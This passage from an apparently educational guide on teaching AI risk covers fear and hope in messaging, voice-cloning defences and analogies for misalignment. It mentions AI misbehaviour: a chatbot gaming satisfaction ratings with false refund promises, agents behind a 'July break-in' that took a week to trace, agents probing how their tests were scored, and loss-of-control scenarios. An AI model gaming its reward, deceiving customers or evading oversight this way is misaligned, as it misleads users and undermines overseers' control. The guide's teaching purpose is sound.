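Readers also found the fear article less credible than the others, which held down their estimates of the risk. One possible reason, from Witte's model, is that frightened people protect themselves by dismissing the message. A simpler explanation is that the article seemed one-sided because it mentioned only dangers. The experiment can't distinguish between the two.

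All three articles increased support for having a federal agency regulate AI. Support was highest after the hope article, but the differences between the three were small enough that they could be due to chance, so the results don't show that hope builds more support than fear. Feeling hopeful doesn't seem to explain the hope article's effect, since people who felt more afraid were more likely to support regulation. But readers of the hope article were more inclined to think that regulation would work (in Witte's terms, their response efficacy was higher), and they trusted the article more.

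Roniger also asked about a six-month pause in some AI development. The fear article had the strongest effect on support for the pause, and hopeful feelings reduced that support. This seems sensible, since people who think the problem is being handled well have less reason to want a pause. Both the fear and the hope article made people a little more likely to say they would read more about the risks or start a conversation about them.

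This doesn't fit the simplest prediction from Witte's model, which is that fear without a remedy leads people to avoid the subject. Readers of the fear article said they wanted to know more. But saying so in a survey takes little effort, as does expressing support for a pause, and nobody checked over the following months whether these readers tried to learn more. The model might still be right about how people respond when they have to live with the idea after the survey.

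Roniger asks people to interpret her results with caution. This was her first study of this kind, and she had one summer to write it up. She says that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and had trouble choosing her statistical methods. A reader of her summary on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that she used only one article for each emotion, so something else about the articles could explain the differences. Her results also cover only opinions and intentions, so they can't show whether the frightened readers understood misalignment any better than the hopeful ones.

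### More anxiety for no gain

The largest experiment on how a message's wording affects anxiety was about COVID-19. Between April and September 2020, Dorison and more than 500 co-authors gave 15,929 people in 84 countries the same four pieces of advice: stay at home, avoid inessential shops, wear a mask and isolate if exposed to the virus. Half read that they had much to gain and could protect themselves and others by following the advice, while the other half read that they had much to lose and could endanger themselves and others if they didn't.

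The people who read about losses were more anxious, scoring 2.58 against 2.30 on a five-point scale (*d* = 0.25). Their intention to follow the advice (0.03) and their support for government measures were almost the same, and they were no keener to learn more about the virus. The increase in anxiety was modest, but nearly one and a half times the difference between people who had been exposed to COVID-19 and people who hadn't.

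The result on intentions is weaker evidence than it looks, because people's average intention to follow the advice was already 6.47 out of 7 and neither message had much room to raise it. The researchers measured anxiety immediately after a single reading, so they can't say how long it lasted. In one earlier experiment they mention, people were more willing to get their child the MMR vaccine after reading about losses. Parents may react differently when the danger is to their children.

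Still, both groups got the same information and instructions, and a few words about loss made one group more anxious. A session leader can easily reword advice to emphasize gains instead of losses. "If you agree on a family code word, you can protect your savings" gives the same advice as "If you don't agree on a code word, you could lose your savings", and it will probably leave people calmer.

Stories about AI can cause anxiety too. *Understanding AI Anxiety in the Workplace* reports a randomised experiment with 314 people, in which reading stories where AI had control over humans made people more anxious about AI replacing them in their jobs. How strongly they reacted depended on how useful they thought AI was, but not on how easy they found it to use. In a second study of 1,189 people, those who saw AI as having more control over humans were also more anxious about their jobs, but this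 survey can't show whether the perception or the anxiety came first.

In the experiment, a story was enough to cause this effect, without anyone losing a job. The result also suggests that a talk may frighten people about something it wasn't meant to cover. A speaker discussing loss of control over AI should be ready for a question from someone who has been thinking about her job in accounts.

### Does knowing more make people less afraid?

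*Artificial Intelligence Competence of K-12 Students Shapes Their AI Risk Perception* (Heilala, Sikström and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 163 students at an upper-secondary school in Finland. The students ticked which of 14 concerns they associated with using AI for schoolwork and rated their own skill with AI. Those who rated themselves lower ticked more concerns in nearly every category. They were more likely to think that AI might make them less creative or less critical, and to fear misusing it by accident or becoming addicted. Among students who rated themselves higher, concerns about bias, inaccuracy, cheating and teachers' rules tended to appear together.

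The word "shapes" in the title is too strong for the study's evidence, as the researchers acknowledge in their limitations section. They asked about skill and concerns at the same time, so they can't tell which came first. Knowing more about AI may make students worry less, but worrying may also make them avoid AI and so never get good at it. Or more confident teenagers may both rate their skills more highly and report fewer worries.

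The skill ratings don't measure knowledge either. All four statements were about using AI tools, for example to search for information, and a student could agree with every one without knowing how developers train a chatbot. A student could also tick a box on the list without being afraid, and a well-informed student could have good reason to tick many. The students came from one school in the middle of a project on AI, and the list covered schoolwork, so their answers don't show how anyone feels about extinction.

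The online course in Cyprus is slightly better evidence, because the same people answered its survey before and after. Their ratings of their own AI literacy rose, and their negative attitudes hardly changed. Roniger's readers, however, rated AI risk higher after learning something about it.

Learning about AI risk will reassure some people and worry others. Someone who has been afraid of a conscious machine that hates people may feel better after learning that today's systems don't need consciousness or hatred to misbehave. Someone who took comfort in the belief that programmers write every rule an AI system follows will probably feel worse after learning that they don't. Both now understand the risk better, so a teacher shouldn't treat a change in how worried the class is as proof that the lesson worked or failed.

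### How much fear to allow

The best argument for accepting some fear is that the subject is frightening. If a speaker explains that some leading researchers think AI could kill everyone, but sounds as if the topic were routine, the audience will reasonably conclude that the speaker doesn't believe it. Keeping people comfortable like this misleads them just as exaggeration does. Fear also seems to do less harm than its opponents suggest. On average, fear appeals in the meta-analysis shifted people towards the advice even when the appeals didn't mention efficacy, and Roniger's frightened readers were more willing to discuss AI risk.

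Fear may have done some good in earlier arguments about technology. The Royal Society's *Communicating AI* (2020) lists lessons from workshops on climate change, nuclear power and genetic modification. One is that stories of extreme fear can have benefits, such as getting people to consider safety early. This point comes from discussion at an event, is not an agreed position, and has no measurements behind it. The report also warns that visions of disaster often fail to convey the risks of today's AI, such as making life worse for people who are already vulnerable. A lesson spent entirely on extinction may well leave out current problems such as deepfakes.

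The first argument against using fear is that most successful fear appeals recommended something the listener could do, like getting a vaccination or a medical check. Nobody can offer a fourteen-year-old an equivalent action against extinction, and the critics expect threats to fail when people lack efficacy. Giving people a real sense of what they can do takes work of its own, and a slide of links at the end probably won't achieve it.

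Frightening messages can also raise fear more than they improve attitudes or behaviour. In the meta-analysis, they raised fear by an average *d* of 1.00 in the 71 groups that reported how afraid they were, and improved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 across all the groups. In the COVID-19 experiment, there was more anxiety and no clear gain. This might be justified in a health campaign if it saves lives, but it is harder to justify in teaching, because pupils can't walk out, some are more easily frightened than others, and the aim is for them to understand the risk rather than to obey.

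Fear also makes it harder to tell whether people have been taught or just pressured. The made-up drug example shows how far people can be swayed when they know nothing about a subject. If a frightened audience agrees with the speaker, their agreement is weak evidence that they followed the argument.

I don't think these arguments are evenly matched on every point, but they allow for a fairly clear rule.

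Frightening facts belong in a session, and a speaker should state them plainly and give people time to react. Adding fear through the delivery, such as with ominous music, a countdown or a description of how everyone would die, is much harder to defend. The best available comparison found no benefit in making a moderately frightening message more frightening, and for most audiences the plain facts about extinction are frightening enough.

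## Hope and the sense of being able to act

After a speaker states a frightening fact, someone in the audience usually asks what they can do about it. The speaker can give a decent answer if the fact was that criminals can clone voices. But a thirteen-year-old who hears that people might lose control of AI has no way to prevent it, and the speaker will be tempted to invent something for them to do.

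### Three kinds of efficacy

Someone can have one kind of efficacy without the others. Many people have heard that they can spot a fake picture by counting the fingers, but newer image programs usually draw hands correctly. A pupil who knows this will have high self-efficacy, because she believes she can count the fingers, but low response efficacy, because she believes counting them probably won't work.

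A man has the opposite problem if he is convinced a family code word would stop a scammer but doubts he would remember to ask for it while his daughter seemed to be sobbing on the phone.

Collective efficacy matters when one person can't do much alone. One girl can't stop a fake nude from going round her school by refusing to forward it. If most pupils refuse, the picture won't get far, but she has to believe the others will join her.

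All three are beliefs, so they can be wrong. A confident speaker could raise an audience's response efficacy by promising that counting fingers always exposes an AI-generated image. A survey at the end of the session would show an improvement, even though the audience had become easier to fool.

### The same five minutes, with and without an action

StaySafeOnline's *AI Fools*, an American awareness campaign, recommends agreeing a "safe word" as a defence against cloned voices. The campaign offers no figures on whether families with a safe word lose less money to scammers. The case for a safe word is that a scammer can use a program to copy a relative's voice but doesn't know what the family has agreed in private.

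Here is a short segment on voice cloning, written both ways for an audience of teenagers.

| Minute | Without an action | With an action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "A criminal finds a recording of someone's voice, perhaps in a video they posted, and uses AI to copy it. Then he rings a relative, who hears that person crying and asking for money." | The same words. |
| 2 | "Developers trained the program on a huge number of recordings, so it can make this voice say anything he types." | The same words. |
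| 3 | "Imagine that your mother picks up. She has known your voice all your life, and she's sure it's you." | "He can copy how you sound, but he doesn't know what you and your mother have agreed in private. Choose a word together. If she gets a call like this, she asks for it." |
| 4 | "These programs keep getting better. You may not be able to tell a copy from the real thing." | In pairs, one pupil plays the crying relative and claims to have forgotten the word. The other practises saying "I'm hanging up and ringing you back on your own number." |
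| 5 | "So be careful." | "Who will you agree a word with, and when will you next see them? Write down the person's name, but not the word." |

Nothing in the first version is false, but "be careful" doesn't give pupils anything specific to do at home. In the second, pupils learn in minute three why the word should work, and in minute four they find out that they can refuse a crying caller. Fear appeals also tended to work better when they included a statement that the recommended action works or that people are able to do it.

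People forget code words, and a scammer can claim to be too upset to remember one. That's why the pupils practise ringing back, which doesn't depend on memory and also protects families who never agreed on a word. It's best to choose the word face to face and to avoid pets' names and anything else that appears on social media.

### Constructive hope and hope based on denial

*Constructive hope* comes from facing a problem and seeing ways to work on it, while hope based on denial comes from believing the problem isn't serious. Both feel pleasant, but they seem to be associated with different behaviour.

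The best-known evidence comes from Maria Ojala's 2012 research on young people and climate change in Sweden, which NAAEE's *Hope Is Important for Engaging Young People in Environmental Issues* summarises for teachers. Ojala surveyed 723 teenagers and 381 young adults. According to *Climate distress and social identity*, her measure of constructive hope covered trust in other people and organisations, trust in the efforts of ordinary people, and seeing the problem more positively, for example by noticing that public awareness has grown.

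Young people with more constructive hope reported doing more for the environment in everyday life, even after Ojala allowed for their values, knowledge, gender and the influence of people around them. Those whose hope rested on denial reported doing less, but among the young adults this link was no longer clear after she allowed for the other factors.

Ojala asked about hope and behaviour in the same questionnaire, so she couldn't show that hope led to action. *Hope and climate-change engagement from a psychological perspective*, a review of this research, argues that taking part in collective action can also create constructive hope.

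Later surveys found a similar pattern. *Hopium or empowering hope* (Geiger, Dwyer and Swim, 2023) combined 46 studies of hope and engagement with climate change. Engagement included behaviour, intentions and support for policies. On a scale from −1 to 1, its correlation was −0.40 with hope based on denial, 0.40 with hope about actions that people could take themselves, and only 0.13 with general hopefulness about climate change.

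Ojala's distinction is harder to apply to AI. Someone who denies that climate change is a problem contradicts a scientific consensus, but some informed people think AI is very unlikely to cause extinction, so a teacher who treated every sceptic as in denial would be taking a side. Asking what someone's hope is based on is more useful. A pupil who thinks companies would notice dangerous behaviour in weaker systems can say what would change his mind, such as a case where a company failed to notice it. A parent who says "they'd never let it get that far" may have a reason, or may just want to end the conversation.

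### Does hopeful teaching change worry or action?

Surveys of hopeful people can't show what happens when a teacher tries to make people hopeful. Experiments can, and their results are mostly disappointing.

Geiger and colleagues found that attempts to create hope increased engagement by an average *d* of 0.08, which is very small. Messages that raised hope more also tended to increase engagement more, but only because of one unusual result, so hope itself may not have been what increased engagement.

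Two longer experiences, a training programme and a climate simulation, did much better (0.49). But neither study had a control group, so the improvement may have had other causes.

*Fear emotion reduces reported mitigation behavior in adolescents subject to climate change* (Wang and Chen, 2022) tested the effects of hope and fear on 1,730 pupils aged 11 to 15 in nine Chinese schools. In each school, one class had no lessons on climate change, and another watched four plain 15-minute lectures over two weeks. Two more classes watched the same lectures with a two-minute clip before each one. One class saw hopeful clips about subjects such as clean energy and the Paris Agreement, and the other saw frightening clips about typhoons and rising seas.

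Lectures without clips did best overall. Compared with the lecture-only classes, pupils who also saw the hopeful clips learned less and reported about as much action. Those who saw the frightening clips reported less action. The researchers measured action by asking pupils what they had done, only three to five days after the last lesson, but they found no sign that either kind of clip helped.

A hopeful message may not reduce worry either. In *Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents*, Benoit, Lowe and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned American teenagers to watch one of three videos, each under two minutes long, and analysed answers from 932 of them. The same 16-year-old actor appeared in all three. In one she described what she and others had achieved, including getting the mayor to add bike lanes. In another she said that nobody cared and she didn't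 know what to do. In the third she talked about a favourite book.

The first video raised the teenagers' ratings of how hopeful they felt and whether they could help, but it did no better than the defeatist video on the researchers' main hope scale. It didn't reduce anxiety compared with the video about the book, and it didn't make the teenagers more likely to say they would act.

Perhaps teachers shouldn't expect hope to replace worry. *Educating for hope and action competence*, a study of secondary schools in England, found that hope and anxiety coexisted. Students were most hopeful when they reported that their teachers accepted negative emotions and kept a positive outlook. This is only a correlation, but neither practice requires teachers to spend money or claim that things will turn out well.

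### What a teacher can offer a thirteen-year-old

No thirteen-year-old can prevent loss of control over advanced AI, and even experts disagree about what would work. A teacher can say this plainly and add that prevention is a job for adults.

Making children responsible for solving a problem may harm them. *Considering the role of behaviors in sustainability and climate change education* describes a psychological explanation for why climate lessons can leave pupils feeling helpless. If pupils think a problem can't be solved, but adults still urge them to solve it through their own behaviour, they may become anxious or depressed, or stop caring. *Adolescents' impairment due to climate anxiety is associated with self-efficacy* reports that only 34% of 45,362 adolescents surveyed in Quebec believed they could do something about climate change, a problem that at least comes with familiar advice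 about personal behaviour.

Teachers can honestly offer people things to do, as long as they are clear about which danger each one addresses. For example, a family code word protects against one kind of scam but does nothing about loss of control over AI.

Pupils can also help a friend if someone makes a fake nude of her. They can refuse to pass it on, tell an adult she trusts, and help her report it to the app where it appeared. They should note where they saw it rather than save a copy, because in many places it is a crime to keep a sexual picture of a child, even a fake one. The benefit of not forwarding the picture is easy to see, because fewer people see it. But nobody can promise her that every copy will disappear.

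Pupils can also try to change school policy, though they don't always succeed, as the students who objected to Sarasota's AI policy found. A narrower request may be more likely to succeed, such as asking the school to name the person to whom pupils should report a deepfake. In a meta-analysis of experiments by Geiger and colleagues, telling people that officials were likely to listen may have made them slightly keener to get involved (*d* = 0.18). That result comes from only two tests and could be due to chance, and it doesn't show that officials do listen.

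Beyond school, pupils can write to a politician, respond to a public consultation and, when they are old enough, vote. One letter is unlikely to change a law, and people who write to politicians about AI want different things. The evidence for taking part is more about its link to coping than its effect on policy. Benoit and colleagues cite a survey in which the link between climate anxiety and symptoms of depression was weaker among people who took collective action. Acting alone was not associated with the same difference. But people who are coping well may simply be more likely to join a group.

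A pupil may ask about working on AI safety as a career. A thirteen-year-old in 2026 won't leave university until about 2035, and nobody knows what the field will need by then. It isn't clear how much existing training programmes help even adults. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* examined 17 of them and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who hadn't taken part. At MATS, one of the more open programmes, 30% of former participants said they would have done it unpaid. People that keen might have entered the field without it. A MATS staff member replied that the main aim is to get talented people into the work faster.

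*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that the field is short of experienced leaders, but that published information about its staffing has many gaps. A teacher can truthfully say that people do this work for a living and that mathematics, computing, law and psychology can all be useful in it. Telling a particular pupil that the field needs her would go too far.

Finally, a teacher can tell pupils who is working on the problem. Besides METR, which investigated the July break-in, some staff at AI companies, universities and government institutes work full-time on testing and controlling these systems. Knowing this doesn't reduce the risk, but it may affect how people feel. *Climate distress and social identity* mentions an American survey in which hope about climate change was most common among people who had seen or heard about what others were doing. In *Understanding what Australians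 find fearful and hopeful about climate change*, respondents also often said that other people's growing awareness gave them hope.

### Is this just busywork?

A sceptical parent could object that these suggestions are meant to make everyone feel better. Her son asked whether AI might kill us all, and the code word and list of organisations he brought home don't answer that question.

She'd be right if the teacher had offered the code word as an answer to his question. A good test is whether the teacher would still recommend the action if it made nobody feel better. A code word passes because it could save somebody's money, but a poster that says "Keep AI safe" probably fails.

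The list of organisations needs a different justification because it isn't an action. A pupil who believes that nobody is trying to prevent a catastrophe is mistaken, just as he would be if he believed that scientists had solved the problem. Correcting him is ordinary teaching, and it would be worth doing even if it made him more worried, as it might if he learned how long OpenAI took to trace the July break-in to its own agents.

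This defence only works if the teacher describes the efforts accurately, including their failures. A list of impressive organisations could easily lead pupils to think the problem is under control.

Twelve of the messages in Geiger and colleagues' analysis told people that society could deal with climate change, for instance by describing new policies or technologies. On average, these messages had almost no effect on engagement (*d* = 0.05), so they neither made people complacent nor motivated them. Wang and Chen's hopeful clips had similar subjects, and the pupils who watched them learned less. Teaching this material as part of the lesson is probably safer than using it to set a mood, although Wang and Chen's experiment didn't compare the two.

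### How AI safety courses fail

*Failure Modes of Teaching AI Safety* lists five ways a course on AI safety can go wrong, two of which are about hope and action. A university teacher wrote the list while preparing to teach such a course for the fourth time. Most of the problems hadn't come up in the teacher's own classes, so the list is informed guesswork.

The first is that "alignment feels like a lost cause". Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. If a course presents the problem as too hard and the time as too short, students may conclude that catastrophe is inevitable. The suggested remedy is to emphasise current work on alignment and governance and point out that students could join in. The teacher was also adding a discussion of proposals to pause AI development.

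This is good advice, but it could lead a course to describe only the research that is going well, so that alignment feels less hopeless. If students ask whether anyone has an alignment method that would reliably work on a far more capable system, the answer is no.

A course can also fail by offering no "actionable next steps", so that it becomes just another course on a student's record. The teacher recommends linking the material to what students already study, such as psychology or economics, and suggesting further courses, careers or activism. University students can follow most of these suggestions soon after the course ends, but thirteen-year-olds mostly can't. Schools also have to be careful about recommending activism on a disputed question.

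A course can also lack context, so that AI seems to become a threat suddenly and without explanation. The teacher addresses this by explaining how researchers arrived at today's chatbots, including an old dispute over whether to program computers with explicit rules or have them learn. A parents' evening is too short for that history, but comparing a junk-mail filter that follows hand-written rules with one that was trained makes much the same point in two minutes.

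Students with technical backgrounds may end up more excited about what AI can do than concerned about what could go wrong. The teacher suggests giving them clear explanations of the underlying ideas, plenty of examples, and language closer to what the industry uses.

Finally, students may ask why the course isn't about sexist or racist algorithms. The teacher can explain that these are a form of misalignment happening now. That explanation often fits. For example, a company that wants the best applicants might train a hiring program on its past decisions and get one that repeats its managers' prejudices. But it doesn't cover every ethical complaint about AI. If a company collects people's photographs without asking and its system does exactly what the company wanted, the problem is the company's aim rather than misalignment.

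### Why false reassurance also fails

Nobody is in a position to say that experts are successfully managing the risk of losing control of AI, even though that is the easiest thing to tell an anxious audience.

*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about agreement among scientists increased people's support for AI. There is no scientific consensus that people will be able to keep control of advanced AI, so a teacher who implies that there is gains the audience's trust by misleading it.

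False comfort also does practical harm. A mother who hears that she would always recognise her child's voice has no reason to agree on a code word. A boy who hears that AI companies have everything under control, and then reads about the July break-in, has good reason to doubt what the same teacher told him about deepfakes.

Honest reassurance consists of statements that are both comforting and true. Most false reassurances have a true version close by.

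| Subject | Goes too far | True |
|---|---|---|
| Voice cloning | "With a code word, you're safe from AI scams." | "A code word makes this scam much harder to pull off." |
| A fake picture of a friend | "We'll get it taken down everywhere." | "We can report it, and you won't have to deal with it alone." |
| The July break-in | "They caught it, so the system works." | "People did stop the agents, though it took too long to find out who was responsible." |
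| Extinction | "That's just science fiction." | "Experts disagree about this, and some of them think it's very unlikely." |
| A pupil's own part | "Your generation will fix this." | "It isn't your job to fix this, though you can help when you're older if you want to." |

A teacher who thinks the odds are bad can honestly make every statement in the right-hand column, and can admit to being worried if a pupil asks. But she shouldn't present her own estimate as the settled view, because nobody knows whether we are doomed or everything will be fine.

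## Analogies for AI risk and where they fail

Few people at a library talk have trained an AI system, so speakers usually compare AI risk with something familiar, such as a genie or an exam. A good comparison can explain a hard idea in a minute, but it can also leave people with a false idea that they may remember longer than anything else in the session.

### How an analogy teaches

An *analogy* is a comparison between two cases whose parts are related in the same way, even if the parts themselves are nothing alike. The best-known account of how people understand analogies is the psychologist Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory. *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) distinguishes attributes, such as being yellow, from relations, such as one thing revolving around another. When people hear an analogy, they match the objects in the two cases, carry the relations across and leave most of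 the attributes behind.

Suppose a teacher says that a hydrogen atom is like the solar system. Her pupils match the nucleus with the sun and the electron with a planet. They conclude that the electron revolves around the nucleus, but not that the nucleus is yellow.

When people hear that an atom is like the solar system, they don't apply every relation between the sun and the planets to the atom. The sun is both hotter and more massive than the planets, but listeners apply only the difference in mass, because it belongs to a connected set of relations that explains why planets orbit the sun. Gentner calls this preference for connected relations *systematicity*. It suggests that an analogy for AI risk should contain a chain of causes rather than a single striking resemblance.

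Two things can also look alike but work differently, as a sunflower and the sun do. Gentner calls this a mere-appearance match and says it explains very little. The glowing blue brain that illustrates many articles about AI is close to a mere-appearance match.

Pupils can reason from an analogy exactly as their teacher intended and still end up with a false belief. For example, pupils who learn that an atom is like the solar system may conclude that electrons circle the nucleus like planets, but physicists no longer think they do.

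### What research on learning suggests

People tend to remember an earlier case when a new one looks like it on the surface. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) describes an experiment in which people had to argue a point using a comparison, and films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*, contained suitable ones. About 70% used the film when the new situation looked similar, compared with 30% when only the underlying relations matched. A pupil who learned about misalignment from King Midas may therefore think of him when a story mentions gold, but not when a hospital's AI system shortens the waiting list by taking people off it.

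Gentner's review cites studies in which children and adults who compared cases were better able to see what the cases had in common and apply it elsewhere, especially if the shared pattern had a name. A teacher could tell the story of Midas, describe a pupil cramming for an exam, ask what the two have in common, and only then introduce the term "specification gaming".

Guidance also helps. In one study in the review, American third graders, aged about eight or nine, understood day and night better when someone guided their comparisons and pointed out which parts corresponded. Young children can recognise shared relations, but they often pay more attention to a conspicuous object. A six-year-old who hears AI compared to a genie may remember the genie and miss what the comparison was meant to explain about AI.

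Comparisons are also harder to follow when similar-looking things play different roles. Gentner and Toupin (1985) studied such comparisons in *Cross-Mapped Analogies*. A teacher could easily create one by comparing an AI tutor with a pupil who crams. The cramming pupil corresponds to the tutor, but the class will naturally match her with the tutor's own pupil. The teacher can avoid the problem by choosing an AI system that doesn't work in a school.

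Because an analogy can lead to false conclusions, a teacher should also say where it fails. Shawn Glynn's Teaching-With-Analogies model, a well-known guide for science teachers, makes this a separate step. Gentner's review cites no test of that step on its own, but it reports that differences tend to stand out once people have matched the parts of the two things being compared. So it makes sense to ask "what's different?" straight after the matching, when the class may be able to answer without help.

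### One analogy worked through in full

The comparison with a pupil who learns to pass the test instead of learning the subject has no obvious original source. It works well with the example of the shop chatbot that raised its satisfaction ratings by promising refunds the shop doesn't give.

| The pupil | The shop's chatbot |
|---|---|
| Her school wants her to understand history. | The shop wants happy customers and honest answers. |
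| Understanding is hard to see, so the school marks an exam. | Honesty is hard to score over thousands of chats, so the shop counts ratings. |
| She keeps the study habits that raise her marks. | Training keeps the adjustments that raise the ratings. |
| Memorising model answers raises her marks, whether or not she understands them. | Promising refunds raises the ratings, whether or not customers ever get the money. |
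| So her marks go up while her understanding stays the same. | So the ratings go up while the answers get less honest. |
| People notice when they ask her something that wasn't in the exam. | People notice when customers try to claim their refunds. |

Each row depends on the ones above it. For example, if the exam measured understanding perfectly, memorising answers wouldn't raise her marks and the rest of the story wouldn't happen. Her age and school uniform don't affect any of these steps, so people are unlikely to apply them to the chatbot.

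The comparison fails when it comes to what is going on in the pupil's head. She wants good marks, and she knows there is a subject she isn't learning. The chatbot needn't know or want anything about ratings, because the training procedure simply adjusted its numbers until the ratings rose. A teacher could say:

> "The comparison stops here, because a pupil who crams knows she's taking a shortcut and could admit it, but we can't assume the chatbot knows or cares that it's making false promises."

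Without that sentence, some students will decide that the chatbot is lazy or dishonest. The comparison also makes misalignment sound fairly harmless, since the worst that happens to a student who crams is that she forgets the material.

### Wishes and runaway brooms

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, has used the story of King Midas to explain misalignment. As AI and Faith retells it, Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, then starved after his food, drink and family turned to gold. He got what he asked for, but his request left out most of what he cared about. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, makes the same point with a genie, joking that our third wish is always to undo the first two.

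The main false idea people take from the Midas story is that AI systems are too literal-minded to know what we mean. If that were the problem, more precise instructions would solve it. But the shop's chatbot could probably have explained what an honest answer was, and it went wrong because of what its training rewarded.

In the Roman poet Ovid's version of the Midas story, the god who granted the wish lets Midas wash away his golden touch in a river. A teacher who tells the version in which Midas starves implies that people won't get a second chance with AI, which experts disagree about.

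In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want. To illustrate this, he noted that magic is literal-minded in many old tales, and gave the genie in the *Arabian Nights* as an example. The genie is an odd choice because it has vowed to kill the fisherman who frees it. A class that hears this story may conclude that AI has to hate us to be dangerous.

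His example of W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" fits much better. A father wishes for £200 on a magic paw, and the money arrives as compensation for his son's death in a factory machine. The story shows that a system can achieve a goal in a way nobody would have accepted, but it's too upsetting for younger children.

Wiener used the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, best known from Goethe's poem, to argue that a machine can work so fast that people learn too late when to turn it off. In the story, a boy enchants a broom to carry water, can't stop it and nearly drowns before his master returns. If the boy had needed to search his master's library for the right spell, Wiener wrote, he might have drowned before finding it. Wiener also gave the example of a bottle factory that is set to produce as much as possible and bankrupts its owner before he learns that he should have stopped it six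 months earlier.

"The Sorcerer's Apprentice" is probably the best of the stories for introducing loss of control to young children. Its main weakness is that the sorcerer comes home and fixes everything. The broom also seems to get out of hand only because the boy is a beginner, but the OpenAI staff who took a week to trace the July attack to their own agents were professionals. Teenagers can discuss whether anyone could step in as the sorcerer does if people lost control of AI. With seven-year-olds, it's enough to ask what the boy should have learned before he started the broom.

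### Bedrooms, tomatoes and pugs

A five-year-old told to tidy his room may push everything under the bed. His mother looks in from the doorway and praises him, so he does it again next time. Like the exam comparison, this one has no obvious original source, but it adds that the trick works only because his mother checks from where she can't see under the bed.

Children understand this at once, often from experience. But they may also conclude that the AI system is being naughty, or that it will grow out of it. Parents may take the comparison further than the speaker intended. *AI is Like…* (Maas, 2023) collects 55 analogies for AI and the policy concerns that each one emphasises. Describing AI as humanity's child, for example, draws attention to our duties as parents. The boy's mother can also look under the bed, but checking the work of a very capable AI system may be much harder.

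People in the AI industry often say that their systems are grown rather than built. The analogy quickly explains that developers choose the conditions for training but not everything that results. It can also lead people to think that AI is alive and wants to survive, or that nobody is responsible for what it does. The comparison also fails because gardeners know what they will get from a tomato seed, whereas developers often can't predict what a new system will be able to do.

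Dog breeding is a closer comparison. Breeders choose which dogs have puppies but don't choose the puppies' genes one by one. Those who selected pugs for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe, which shows that selecting for one trait can bring another that nobody wanted. The drawback is that people feel sorry for pugs. According to Maas's survey, comparing AI with animals raises questions about empathy and rights, and these could easily take over a short lesson. A teacher can prevent this by explaining that the comparison is about how breeders choose, not what it is like to be a dog.

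### Gorillas

The ancestors of gorillas also gave rise, by chance, to humans, who now dominate the world while gorillas live much as they did before. Campanella (2024) calls the worry that AI could come to dominate us in the same way the "gorilla problem", and Envisioning's *Gorilla Problem* credits Russell with popularising the comparison. Its strength is that it doesn't assume AI would be malicious. Hardly anyone hates gorillas, but their survival depends on what people decide to do with their forests.

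The biggest difference is that gorillas never designed humans. They couldn't test early humans, change how they behaved or decide not to make any more of them. Evolution also gave humans a drive to survive and have children, and developers don't have to train AI systems for either. People who miss these differences may think our future is already settled, because they know how things turned out for the gorillas.

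The gorilla comparison also suggests that intelligence is a single scale, with gorillas below us and AI eventually above us. Russell himself rejects this picture, pointing out that a search engine remembers well but can't plan, while a chess program has the opposite strengths and weaknesses.

The gorilla comparison is alarming, partly because there is nothing gorillas could have done. It suits teenagers old enough to dispute it.

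### Planes, medicines and bombs

A calmer approach is to compare AI with products that people already expect to be tested. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks*, advice for people who want to raise concerns about AI, recommends starting with what everyone wants from technology. Nobody wants a car that blows up or a medicine with unexpected side effects, and we wouldn't fly in a plane that hadn't been thoroughly tested. The comparison shows that asking for safety tests is normal.

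The comparison with aircraft wrongly suggests that we already know how to test AI to the same standard. Engineers understand why a wing stays up, but they don't understand AI as well. Unlike a wing, an AI agent can also try to find out how its test is scored, as the agents in July seem to have done. And investigators can study a crash and make the next plane safer, but if AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to learn from it.

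Comparing AI to medicines has a similar problem, because regulators approve a medicine for particular uses, while people can use one AI system for thousands of jobs. The Rockefeller Foundation cites the proposal for "a Food and Drug Administration for AI", named after the American medicines regulator, as a comparison that can emphasise some features of AI while hiding others.

According to Maas's survey, comparing AI with nuclear weapons emphasises races between countries and the spread of dangerous technology. The comparison can show older students that rival governments have negotiated over something that could kill millions of people. But a bomb normally goes off because somebody decides to use it, so students are likely to learn about misuse rather than misalignment. The comparison also leaves out AI's everyday uses, such as help with homework, and governments can track uranium more easily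 than copies of a computer program.

Comparing AI to nuclear weapons is also politically loaded. Making Science Public (2024) quotes the argument that regulation inspired by this comparison would protect technology companies from competition without preventing anyone from building powerful AI.

Wiener imagined a case that involves both nuclear war and misalignment, in which a machine learns from war games when to launch nuclear weapons. He warned that if the rules for winning the games differ from what the country wants, the machine might win on points at the cost of the nation's survival.

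### The eight compared

The ratings for alarm and the suggested ages are judgements based on the content of each comparison, not the results of trials with children.

| Analogy | Source | Idea it carries | False idea it invites | Alarm | From age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| King Midas or the genie | Greek myth and the *Arabian Nights*; applied to AI by Russell and Wiener | You can get what you asked for and lose what you wanted. | AI is too literal to know what we mean. | Medium | 8 (15 for the monkey's paw) |
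| The sorcerer's apprentice | Goethe's poem; applied to machines by Wiener | Starting something is easier than stopping it. | An expert will come and fix it. | Low to medium | 7 |
| A pupil who learns to pass the test | None known | A score can rise without what it is meant to measure. | AI is lazy or knows it is cheating. | Low | 10 |
| A child who hides the mess | None known | A poor check can reward a bad result. | AI is naughty and will grow out of it. | Very low | 5 |
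| A plant or animal, grown not built | A common saying; Maas lists related comparisons | Developers don't choose every result of training. | AI is alive, and nobody is responsible for it. | Low | 8 |
| Humans and gorillas | Popularised by Russell | A more capable species can gain power over another without malice. | The outcome is already settled. | High | 14 |
| Testing planes or medicines | Everyday comparison; recommended by the Center for AI Safety | It is normal to demand tests before release. | We already have tests that good for AI. | Low | 9 |
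| Nuclear weapons | Common in policy debates, according to Maas | Rivals can negotiate over a danger to everyone. | AI is dangerous only if someone chooses to use it as a weapon. | Very high | 15 |

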